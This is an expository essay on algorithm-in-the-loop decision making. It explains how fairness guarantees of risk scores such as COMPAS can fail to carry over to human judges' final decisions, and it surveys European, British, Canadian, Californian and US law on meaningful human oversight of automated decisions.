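# Does a human decision-maker change what an algorithm can guarantee? The principles and limits of algorithm-in-the-loop design

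## What an algorithm guarantees and what a human decision-maker can change

In algorithm-in-the-loop decision making, an algorithm informs a decision and a person makes it. A judge sees a score for a defendant's risk of rearrest and then decides whether to release him. A loan officer sees a predicted chance of default. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a welfare case in which a register of algorithms presents a program called Avola as a support tool for caseworkers, who keep the final say on benefit claims. People often keep the final say even where the algorithm performs better than they do. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) attributes this to regulations and ethical principles that require humans to remain accountable for consequential choices.

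Developers and auditors can examine such an algorithm before anyone acts on its output, and may show that it errs in no more than a stated share of cases or that its mistakes fall equally on two groups. A guarantee is a property of this kind that has been shown, by proof or testing, to hold under stated conditions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, used the word in this sense when they asked what protection against bias people should demand of a risk score. They also noted that the score is often only an "input" to a larger decision-making process.

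A guarantee applies to the algorithm's recommendation, such as a score, a label or a set of options. The people concerned are affected by the final decision, which a human makes after receiving the recommendation. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) presents the process as a chain from data to algorithm to recommendation to human to decision. A test of the algorithm covers this chain only as far as the recommendation, so it does not account for private information about the case, prejudice or fatigue that may affect what the human decides.

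*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a CCC workshop report, states that even if an algorithm's output meets fairness requirements, the actual decisions may not meet them unless the decision-maker strictly follows the algorithm. An algorithm whose output violates some measure of fairness also does not necessarily leave people worse off than they were without it. The report cites a case in which algorithmic screening of job applications reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates.

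### The origin of the term

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, introduced "algorithm-in-the-loop" as the reverse of an older expression. Human-in-the-loop computing uses people to make up for the weaknesses of a machine: they label photographs or correct errors, and success means that the machine performs better. In a bail hearing the algorithm is there to help the judge, so the judge's decision is the thing to measure. (The words had appeared before, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges, but in engineering work on simulation and modelling.)

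Later the same year, Green and Chen proposed three principles for such settings in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should be able to judge their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and rely on the algorithm accordingly. And they should use it without bias by race, gender, or other sensitive attributes. An algorithm cannot satisfy these principles by itself because they depend on how people behave. In Green and Chen's experiments, lay participants reliably met only the first.

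Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, state that the primary outcome of interest in evaluation is what the human decides. This makes evaluation much harder, because a developer can test an algorithm on stored records, but testing final decisions requires observing people as they make them. Judges in one county may also decide differently from judges in the next, and the same judges may decide differently a year later.

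### Forms of human involvement

How much a human can change depends on their role in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies these roles by what happens if the human does nothing. The human is a "gate" if no decision is made, and a "switch" if the algorithm's output takes effect anyway. A switch can redirect the process but is not needed for it to run.

A judge who decides every case with an algorithm's advice is a gate. This is the usual form in research. In more than 95% of the systems reviewed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input. A mandatory sign-off is also a gate, however routine it is, so an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without reading them has the same causal position as a judge who thinks about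 each one. Designers can vary this form by allowing the algorithm to give no recommendation, as *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) does, which forces the person to make an active decision.

Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", which an older scale of automation puts on adjacent levels. Under a veto, the algorithm's decision stands in any case that nobody looks at. The algorithm's guarantee need not hold even for these cases. If the overseer tends to override one sort of case, the remaining cases are no longer the mix on which the developers tested the algorithm, and its error rate among them may be higher or lower than the tested figure.

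In a third arrangement, the human takes only the cases that the system passes on. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) call this "learn to abstain" in *AI, Meet Human*. A further component assigns each case to either the machine or the person, and only that one decides it. In their running example, a large online forum, the program might settle most messages by itself and send the doubtful ones to moderators, who then have no recommendation to follow or reject. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a related, one-sided arrangement for allocating humanitarian aid. The system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own, so a person must approve every rejection.

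In an appeal, a human reviews the decision after it has taken effect, usually because the affected person has complained. An appeal can correct only the cases that reach it, so people who do not know that they can object, or have no time to, keep the decision they got. In a periodic audit, the auditor changes how the system will treat later cases but does not correct past ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a human who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance "over the loop".

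European law uses more than one of these forms. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as requiring a gate. Baum and Laux classify the human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as a switch. The line between a recommendation and a decision can also be disputed. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can already amount to an automated decision.

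### The guarantees on one example

Suppose a tool flags defendants who it predicts will reoffend, and it is used on two groups of 100 people. In Group 1, 56 people will reoffend, compared with 42 in Group 2. In each group, the tool flags 70% of those who will reoffend and 30% of those who will not. Any number of people below that is not a whole number is an average.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
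| Will reoffend, flagged | 39.2 | 29.4 |
| Will reoffend, not flagged | 16.8 | 12.6 |
| Will not reoffend, flagged | 13.2 | 17.4 |
| Will not reoffend, not flagged | 30.8 | 40.6 |
| Total flagged | 52.4 | 46.8 |

The base rates of 56% and 42% come from *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2017), which gives them as the reoffending rates of African-American and white defendants in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. They are best taken as illustrative, because the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the analysis that set off the dispute, give 51% and 39%. The 70% and 30% are invented and more favorable than the results of the real tool, which wrongly marked 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23% of white ones.

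Accuracy is the share of recommendations that turn out right. It is 70 out of 100 in both groups (39.2 + 30.8 in Group 1 and 29.4 + 40.6 in Group 2).

Equalized odds is a condition that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined. Among people with the same true outcome, the output must not depend on the group:

Pr(flag | Group 1, outcome) = Pr(flag | Group 2, outcome), for each of the two outcomes.

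The tool meets equalized odds. It flags 39.2/56 = 29.4/42 = 70% of those who will reoffend in each group, and 13.2/44 = 17.4/58 = 30% of those who will not. Equal opportunity, from the same paper, requires only one of these equalities: people who deserve the favourable decision must receive it at the same rate in every group. Here the favourable decision is not being flagged, and 70% of those who will not reoffend receive it in both groups. A tool could meet equal opportunity and still flag reoffenders at different rates in the two groups.

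Calibration concerns stated probabilities: of the cases given a probability of 70%, 70% should turn out true. Say the tool prints "69%" beside every flag. Over both groups together this is right, since 68.6 of the 99.2 flagged people will reoffend. Within the groups it is wrong. A flag means a 75% chance in Group 1 (39.2 of 52.4) and a 63% chance in Group 2 (29.4 of 46.8). The reason is an identity that Morgan and Pass use in their proof, and which for this example reads:

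odds of reoffending, given a flag = odds in the group × (share of reoffenders flagged ÷ share of others flagged).

For Group 1 this gives 56/44 × 70/30 = 2.97, and for Group 2 it gives 42/58 × 70/30 = 1.69. Equalized odds makes the last factor the same for both groups, so the odds after a flag differ only because the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result for risk scores: a tool can be calibrated within each group and also give the groups equal average scores among people with the same true outcome only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. A judge who knows a defendant's group therefore has some reason to interpret the same flag differently for each group.

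An error limit caps how often the output is wrong. The tool errs on 30 people in each group, so it meets a limit of 30%. Some error limits apply to a prediction set, a short list of possible answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%.

If the judge detains exactly the people with flags, all these properties carry over to the decisions. Hardt and colleagues point out that any rule that uses only the score preserves equalized odds, and Morgan and Pass make the same point about a decision-maker who looks only at the output. For example, a judge who detained a random half of the flagged defendants would detain 35% of future reoffenders and 15% of the others in both groups. Equalized odds would still hold, but the accuracy of the decisions would fall to 57% in Group 1 and 64% in Group 2.

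Whether the final decisions stay within the error limit depends on which cases the judge changes. If she overturns ten correct recommendations in each group, 40 decisions in 100 are wrong, even though the tool still errs on 30. If private information leads her to overturn ten mistaken ones instead, 20 are wrong. We can't predict from the guarantee which will happen.

### Three comparisons

Whether a human assisted by an algorithm does well depends on the comparison, which can be with the human alone, the algorithm alone, or the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues call outperforming the human alone "augmentation" and outperforming the better of the two "synergy", which is also known as complementarity.

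Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the algorithm alone 73%, and people with the algorithm 69%. Using the algorithm therefore helped people get 14 more reviews right per 100, but they still got 4 fewer right than the algorithm did alone. Whether the combination counts as an improvement depends on which baseline is used. (Green and Chen's first experiment found the same pattern, with scores of 0.756 for people alone, 0.786 for people with the tool and 0.807 for the tool alone.) In a bird-classification task with the same design, people scored 81%, the algorithm 73% and the two together 90%, so the combination beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task overall are also better at telling when to trust the algorithm.

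The opposite can also happen. If the birdwatchers had scored 77% with the algorithm's help, they would have beaten the algorithm but done worse than they did on their own. Detecting both kinds of failure requires comparing the assisted score with the better of the algorithm's score and the birdwatchers' unaided score.

Averages over many experiments show the same split. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people assisted by AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, made the same comparisons for generative AI and found a gain of 0.53 and a loss of 0.35. The gain is based on 1,955 results, but the loss is based on only the 171 that also measured the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, cannot be used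 to tell whether the human improved on the AI.

The right comparison depends on the choice being made. A court that will leave decisions to judges either way, and is considering whether to buy them a tool, needs to compare judges who use the tool with judges who don't. Anyone who defends the human as a safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes is claiming that the human improves on the algorithm, and so needs to compare the final decisions with the algorithm's own. The same two comparisons apply to fairness, with disparity measured instead of accuracy. The tool in the example has equal error rates across the groups, so on that measure the final decisions can only match it or do worse. They may still be much more even than the decisions the same judges would have made without it.

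## The view that a human with the final say makes the system safer

People who defend the human as a safeguard usually begin by pointing to facts that an algorithm has no way to receive. The Dutch data protection authority gives several examples in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), its March 2025 consultation text for guidance published in final form that July. A monitoring program marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but his manager sees that he had a dentist's appointment. A fraud detector flags an exceptionally high amount, which a caseworker recognises as the result of a misplaced comma. Another program draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that a person left empty because the address is protected.

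Developers also have to decide in advance which exceptions to write into the software, whereas a person can deal with exceptions as they arise, including ones nobody foresaw. The authority describes a human as a possible protection against "machine errors and digital rigidity". *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about civil servants, who can consider someone's circumstances while deciding. An algorithm places each person on one side of a fixed boundary, and any correction for their circumstances comes afterwards.

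People can also argue with a human decision-maker. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed people who let out holiday homes, and one of them wanted civil servants involved because, even if some owners lie, "you still give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue". A human decision-maker can also answer for the result. A claimant's lawyer can ask a caseworker why she refused a benefit, and the caseworker's employer can retrain or dismiss her. Nobody can hold a risk score to account in this way, although they can do so with the officials who bought it.

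The authority recommends that the algorithm supply general patterns and the human attend to the individual case. It does not think that people always decide better. It accepts that they are biased and struggle to weigh many factors at once, and that removing their biases may sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm instead.

### The argument from extra information

A standard result in decision theory supports this view. Someone who reasons correctly cannot expect to do worse by having more information, provided that the information is free and she may ignore it. For a judge who receives a recommendation, let

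- y be what will turn out to be true, such as whether the defendant reoffends,
- x be what the judge can see for herself,
- r be the recommendation,
- a be her decision, and U(a, y) the value of that decision if y is true.

Without the recommendation r, the decision-maker can expect a utility of at most max_a E[U(a, y) | x]. With it, she can choose the best decision for each recommendation she might receive, so her expected utility is E[ max_a E[U(a, y) | x, r] | x ]. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because she can still make the decision she would have made without the recommendation, and she changes it only when she expects the change to be an improvement.

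By the same reasoning, the judge can expect to do at least as well as the algorithm alone, because one of her possible policies is to always follow its recommendation. If x sometimes gives her a good reason to depart from the recommendation, she does better. An ideal judge would therefore never do worse than the better of the two baselines, and would often achieve complementarity.

In Group 1 from the earlier example, 56 of 100 defendants will reoffend. Suppose the judge only wants to be right as often as possible, which is a poor rule for real bail decisions but keeps the sums simple. If she knows only the group's rate, she does best by detaining everyone, and is right about 56 people. If she detains only those whom the tool flags, she is right about 70. She might then learn that 12 of the flagged defendants have just started a treatment programme that is missing from the tool's data. If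 only 3 of the 12 will reoffend, she should release them all, which makes her right about 76 people. If 8 will reoffend, she should follow the tool and stay at 70. She does no worse than the tool in either case, as long as she knows which case she is in.

The result is about averages. With the tool, the judge releases 16.8 people who reoffend and whom she would otherwise have detained. Her decisions are still better overall because she also releases 30.8 people who will not reoffend.

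The argument needs several assumptions:

1. The judge knows how much the recommendation is worth, including how far it overlaps with what she already knows. If the tool has counted a defendant's earlier arrests and she then raises her own estimate because of the same arrests, she has counted them twice. Green and Chen's lay participants could not judge a recommendation's worth reliably.
2. She shares the aim by which others judge the system. The argument promises an improvement by her own standard only. A judge who fears bad headlines after a release more than she minds a needless detention will use better information to avoid the headlines. The Dutch authority gives the example of an intermediary that handles insurance claims and instructs its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.
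3. Reading the recommendation costs nothing. If a caseworker has ten minutes per case and spends five of them on a score, she may lose the conversation in which the private information would have come up.
4. She can still do everything she could do before. The authority warns that software may offer only yes or no where an assessor used to work out a tailored solution. Fear can narrow the choice as well. Polish employment offices gave staff a handbook which stated that the system recorded every change, and staff rarely went against the algorithm because they were afraid of punishment for errors.
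5. The tool does not change how other people behave. Applicants may learn which answers lower a score, for example, and the recommendation is then worth less than it was in testing.

Even with all five in place, the argument is about the average value of the decisions and does not show that errors fall equally on different groups. A judge could be right more often overall while the gap in error rates between two groups grows.

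Real judges and caseworkers meet these conditions to some degree, and the argument gives no figure for how much they lose when they fall short. One can read much of the law on human oversight as an attempt to bring working conditions closer to the list. (Ben Green's survey of oversight policies questions whether people can do the job at all.)

### What the law requires of the human

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions only if they have legal effects or affect people in a similarly significant way. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.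 Under Article 22, a human can therefore keep a decision outside the prohibition by taking a meaningful part in it beforehand, and can also provide a remedy by intervening afterwards.

The first role gives organisations a reason to add a person for appearances. Under European guidelines quoted by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, organisations cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The SCHUFA judgment goes further. According to a paper of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the judgment means that if the outcome of an application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, the decision counts as automated even though a human makes the final decision.

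Whether the human involvement is real can matter legally. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), took the view that public bodies may select people for checks by algorithm without a specific law, provided that they have examined the risk of discrimination beforehand and that a meaningful human assessment follows. Without that assessment, an agency may need legislation. The authority later raised concerns about the tax administration, the Belastingdienst. According to the Belastingdienst's policy response, one concern was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet show that it did.

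The authority's 2025 text sets out requirements for human assessors that match the assumptions above fairly closely. Assessors must be able to consider all relevant factors, including information that the algorithm lacks. They need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results and how often it is wrong. They also need enough time, and the power to overrule the algorithm without being punished for a mistake. The authority adds that they may still face consequences for incorrect decisions, which leaves employers with a difficult distinction to make. It suggests using a team where one person cannot master both the subject and the software.

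It also proposes ways to check whether the intervention works. An organisation can count how often assessors reject the output, though the authority treats this only as a starting point. A low count could mean that the algorithm is good or that assessors aren't reading its output. A more informative test is to insert deliberately wrong outputs and see whether assessors catch them. Organisations can also have assessors decide some cases before seeing the algorithm's answer, or mix randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected, so that assessors cannot assume the algorithm selected everyone on the list.

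Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, enacted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against over-relying on them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. This oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Organisations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer could satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR with a capable recruiter and still fall short under the AI Act if the software gave her no usable way to see where its ranking was unreliable.

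Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. Systems at the two lower levels may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

American courts have relied on the human for a different purpose, to justify using risk scores in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score. He argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, and that a score based on group statistics denied him an individualized sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider such a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison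 someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required each score to come with written warnings, including that the method is a trade secret and that studies had questioned how the tool classifies minority defendants.

The court accepted a secret method because the judge had discretion. But a judge who reads the warnings learns that she should be cautious and doesn't learn how cautious to be. She cannot work out how much weight the score deserves in the case before her, so the first assumption in the list is not met.

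### The rules in force in December 2026

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026 to systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk because of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among these uses. Shortly before the rule was due to apply, the European Parliament and Council postponed it to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028.

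A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A welfare agency that starts using a scoring tool in mid-2027 could therefore run it for three years before Article 14 applied, while Article 14 might never apply to a private lender's tool if its design did not change significantly.

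Legislators cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the standard on quality management in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The 2026 regulation also softened a duty that matters for overseers and was already in force. Organisations no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI have sufficient AI literacy, but they must take measures to support its development.

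Article 22 of the GDPR does apply, though the EU is revising the GDPR as well. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come. Article 22 remains unchanged until those negotiations produce a law.

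Britain has already changed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". It lets organisations make such decisions more freely than before, except with sensitive data such as health records, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In effect, many decisions that used to need a human's involvement before they were made now need it only afterwards, if the person affected asks for it.

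The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, but California's privacy regulations contain one of the more exact state definitions of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. As under Article 22, a process with enough human involvement falls outside the rules, so Californian businesses have the same incentive to claim that a human is involved.

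### Guarantees about procedure

The argument so far has concerned outcomes, such as how many decisions are right and who is affected by the errors. Several of these laws also cover how the decision is made, giving the person concerned a hearing, reasons, and someone to appeal to. Hogan Lovells reports that the Dutch authority sees an explanation as a way for people to check whether an organisation has used accurate data lawfully, and then to exercise their rights under Article 22.

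This kind of guarantee can hold even if accuracy does not improve. Suppose the judge in the example gives every flagged defendant in Group 1 a proper hearing and releases ten of them, five of whom she should have detained. The decisions are still right for 70 people in 100 and the error limit has not changed, but 52 people have had a chance to contest the flag, and each can ask the judge to explain her decision.

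Procedural guarantees are also easier to check than claims about outcomes. An agency can check whether a claimant received reasons by looking in the file, but to find out whether an official's overrides reduce error, it has to know what would have happened if it had decided those cases differently.

The two kinds of guarantee are not fully separate, though. A hearing before someone who can never change the result is worth little, and the Dutch authority says that assessors' work in general loses its function if it becomes routine and has no influence on the outcome. The procedural guarantee therefore requires that the human be able to change the decision, but not that her changes improve the average result.

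A human may also not be the best source of reasons. The authority concedes that people cannot explain how they reach a decision as clearly as they can explain an algorithm, and that a human judgment is sometimes "nothing more than a feeling". A simple rule-based program can show exactly which rule an applicant failed to meet. A person has a clearer advantage in hearing an objection that the program has no field for.

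### Whether people see human intervention as fairer

If a human adds value apart from better outcomes, we might expect the people affected to notice. Yurrita and colleagues tested this with a system that Amsterdam designed to rank reports of illegal holiday rentals but never used. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to tourists. Many welcomed an algorithm for the first screening, and 13 mentioned its capacity to process data. Eight expected civil servants to correct its mistakes. Twenty judged the integrity of the process by the basis for the decision, and they wanted to know which rule they had broken.

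The researchers then showed written scenarios to 223 people online. In some, software assessed the report and a warning letter went out based on its output. In others, the software screened the report and a civil servant used her own judgment to decide whether to send the letter. The scenarios also varied in whether the software applied rules or calculated a probability, and in whether it used public registers or camera footage. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations and rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, then the fairness of the process.

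Participants rated the version with the civil servant as more able and more benevolent, as the researchers had predicted. The civil servant's presence had a large effect on perceived ability, accounting for about a third of the variation in those ratings. The average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, so participants still tended to think the decision-maker did not wish them well. Neither rules nor public data made a significant difference to perceived integrity in the planned tests, although interviewees had asked for them.

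In an exploratory analysis, participants rated fairness about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when a civil servant decided. The analysis also suggested that they saw the process as fairer because they thought the decision-maker was more able and more honest. That explanation is less secure because participants rated fairness last, straight after a long series of questions about the decision-maker's qualities, and those questions may have shaped what they took fairness to mean.

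Two earlier experiments that Yurrita and colleagues review found no significant difference between automated decisions and decisions with a human involved, and a third found one only under some conditions. The researchers suspect that their own result differed because of the human's role. In most of the earlier work the human supervised the algorithm, whereas their civil servant made the decision herself. This explanation would fit the distinction between a switch and a gate, but it remains a guess because they did not include a supervising human for comparison. They also did not test a civil servant working without software, so the results cannot show whether adding the algorithm made the process seem less fair.

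The study supports a modest form of the procedural claim. People rate a process more highly when they read that an official will use her own judgment, at least when the case involves a warning letter about a holiday flat. However, the participants were imagining someone else's case and had no hearing or appeal to assess. If officials in a real city approved every flag without reading it, the owners who received the letters could not easily tell, and might rate the process just as highly.

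## The view that an algorithm's guarantee does not carry over to the final decision

The argument from extra information does not address how a capable judge's mistakes are distributed across groups. Several theorists, making the same assumptions about the judge, have found that the information that improves her decisions can also undo the equal treatment that the algorithm provided.

### Decisions based only on the output

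The guarantee does carry over if, as in the earlier example, the judge acts only on the tool's output. Her chance of detaining someone then depends only on what the tool printed, so for a defendant with a given true outcome,

Pr(detained | group, outcome) = sum over all outputs of Pr(detained | output) × Pr(output | group, outcome).

The first factor on the right is the judge's rule, which does not depend on the group. If the tool meets equalized odds, the second factor is the same for both groups, so the left side must be too. Computer scientists call this property closure under post-processing. Morgan and Pass prove that it also holds approximately. If the tool's rates for two groups differ by a factor of at most 1.1, so do the rates of the final decisions, even if the judge decides partly at random.

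They measure the difference as a ratio because subtraction can hide discrimination when the rates are low. If a program randomly picks 1% of a minority for weapons searches, and nobody else, the groups' search rates differ by only one percentage point, but the ratio between them is infinite.

Some weaker fairness measures may not hold for the final decisions even when a judge follows the algorithm's output mechanically. For risk scores, Kleinberg and colleagues required only that people with the same outcome have the same average score in each group. Morgan and Pass give a counterexample in which, among people with a certain outcome, half of the first group score 0 and half score 0.75. In the second group, half score 0, a quarter score 0.5 and a quarter score 1. Both groups average 0.375, but a judge who acts on every score of 0.75 or more will act on 50% of the first group and 25% of the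 second. Comparing only the averages would not reveal this difference.

A cut-off can also magnify an existing difference. *Mind the Gap* (2024) gives a hiring example in which men and women differ by 2% in both their real outcomes and their predicted scores. Once an employer hires by cut-off, the difference becomes 100%, with everyone of one gender hired and nobody of the other. This would happen if every man scored 51%, every woman scored 49%, and the cut-off were 50%. A cut-off can also shrink a large difference in scores.

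### A judge who also knows the group

Hardt and colleagues repaired a score that fails equalized odds by letting the decision rule use the group as well as the score. They set different cut-offs for different groups, with some randomness where necessary, until the error rates matched. A judge who can see a defendant's group can also treat the same score differently for different groups, and she may push the error rates further apart.

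In the running example, the tool meets equalized odds, but a flagged person has a 75% chance of reoffending in Group 1 and a 63% chance in Group 2. An unflagged person has a 35% chance in Group 1 (16.8 of 47.6) and a 24% chance in Group 2 (12.6 of 53.2). A judge who wants good outcomes will detain people whose risk is above a threshold that depends on how she weighs the two kinds of mistake. Her threshold is 50% if she thinks a wrongful detention and a wrongful release are equally bad, and 70% if she thinks a wrongful detention is 7/3 times as bad.

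| Risk above which the judge detains | Detained in Group 1 | Detained in Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 24% | Everyone | Everyone |
| 24% to 35% | Everyone | Flagged people |
| 35% to 63% | Flagged people | Flagged people |
| 63% to 75% | Flagged people | Nobody |
| Above 75% | Nobody | Nobody |

The judge with the 50% threshold detains flagged people in both groups, so equalized odds holds for her decisions. The judge with the 70% threshold detains flagged people only in Group 1. Under her decisions, a person who would not have reoffended has a 30% chance of detention in Group 1 and no chance in Group 2. She applies the same risk threshold to everybody, and the tool's error rates are identical across the groups, yet her own error rates are about as unequal as they could be with this tool.

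Only thresholds in the second and fourth rows cause a problem here, and together they span about 24 of 100 percentage points. A finer score leaves less room for this problem. Suppose the tool's score is equally common among reoffenders and others, so it gives the judge no information. She has only the base rates, 56% for Group 1 and 42% for Group 2. With a threshold of 50%, she would detain the Group 1 defendant and release the Group 2 defendant, although both got the same score.

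### Morgan and Pass's theorem

Morgan and Pass turned this observation into a general result about two requirements, one on the tool and one on its user.

- *Fair treatment* is equalized odds with a tolerance. Among people with the same true outcome, the chance of any given output may differ between groups by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number (for small ε, e^ε is about 1 + ε).
- *Rational fairness* means that the judge can afford to ignore the group. For every set of possible decisions, and every way of valuing them by their fit with the true outcome, there must be a rule based on the output alone that does almost as well as the best rule. "Almost" again means within a factor of e^ε, and the rule has to come that close for each output in each group.

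With both tolerances at zero, a tool can satisfy both requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. Morgan and Pass call these cases "trivial" because an obvious tool works in each. If base rates are equal, a tool that gives everyone the same output treats the groups alike and gives the judge no reason to consider group membership. If prediction is perfect, the tool can give the correct answer for each person, and group membership adds no information.

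Rational fairness requires each output to indicate the same risk in both groups. Suppose that a flag instead indicates a higher risk in one group than in the other. Morgan and Pass give the judge a choice between a safe option with a fixed payoff and a risky one that pays only if the person has the predicted outcome. They set the fixed payoff between the risky option's expected payoffs for the two groups. The judge then does best by taking the risky option for the higher-risk group and the safe option for the other, so ignoring the group lowers her expected payoff.

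The second step uses the identity from the earlier example: a group's odds of reoffending after a flag equal its overall odds multiplied by the ratio of the flag rate among reoffenders to the flag rate among everyone else. Fair treatment makes that ratio equal across the groups, and the first step established that the odds after a flag are equal too. The groups' overall odds, and therefore their base rates, must then be equal. The identity fails only where it would require dividing by zero. This happens when people who will reoffend never receive the same output as people who will not, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

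Fair treatment and rational fairness generally conflict even when small deviations from each are allowed. If a tool meets fair treatment within ε and rational fairness within ε/5, for ε up to 3/2, then either the data allow perfect prediction or the base rates differ by a factor of at most e^(4ε). The rates of 56% and 42% differ by a factor of 1.33. Without perfect prediction, no tool for these two groups can keep its output rates within a factor of 1.07 of each other and also leave every judge with less than 1.4% to gain from looking at the group. A gain of 1.4% might be too small to influence any judge, but it is a lower bound, and a particular tool may leave the judge with more to gain. With three or more outcomes, such as no offence, a minor one and a violent one, the two exceptions can combine. The data must then separate some sets of outcomes perfectly, and base rates must be close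 within each set.

A designer can still satisfy either requirement alone. Suppose a different tool's flag meant a 75% chance of reoffending in both groups, and no flag meant a 35% chance. A judge who saw its output would gain nothing by knowing the group. But with a base rate of 42%, the tool could flag only 17 people in Group 2. It would catch 30% of the reoffenders there and wrongly flag 7% of the others, compared with 70% and 30% in Group 1. The unequal treatment would now come from the tool, and an auditor would find it. An audit of the original tool finds nothing wrong because the difference appears only once somebody acts on its output.

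This differs from the result of Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved a conflict between two properties of a single score. Morgan and Pass treat one of those properties, calibration, as a matter of accuracy and replace it with the judge's incentives.

The theorem assumes a judge who knows both groups' base rates and how often the tool flags each kind of person, sees only the tool's output and the person's group, and cares only about how well her decision fits the outcome. It does not cover a judge who values equal treatment for its own sake, or one who does not know how informative a flag is in each group. Rational fairness also covers every possible way of valuing decisions, so a tool fails it if even one conceivable judge would gain by discriminating. The theorem establishes that the incentive to discriminate exists, but not how many real judges have it or act on it.

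Morgan and Pass also take base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption and lets people choose whether to comply with a rule, given what they stand to gain or lose from being classified. Changing the stakes can then equalize the base rates, which makes equal error rates compatible with flags that mean the same in both groups. But if compliance is systematically more burdensome for one group, the stakes have to differ between the groups, which is itself a form of unequal treatment. If neither group's burden is systematically greater, equal stakes can be enough, though the incentives may no longer be properly aligned.

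### Forbidding the judge to use the group

One reply is that judges are not allowed to do what the theorem's judge does. American discrimination law, as *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) summarises it, recognises "disparate treatment", which means deliberately treating someone differently because they belong to a protected class. It makes no difference whether a human or an algorithm made the prediction behind the decision. (The law also recognises "disparate impact", a disproportionate harm to a protected class whatever anyone intended.)

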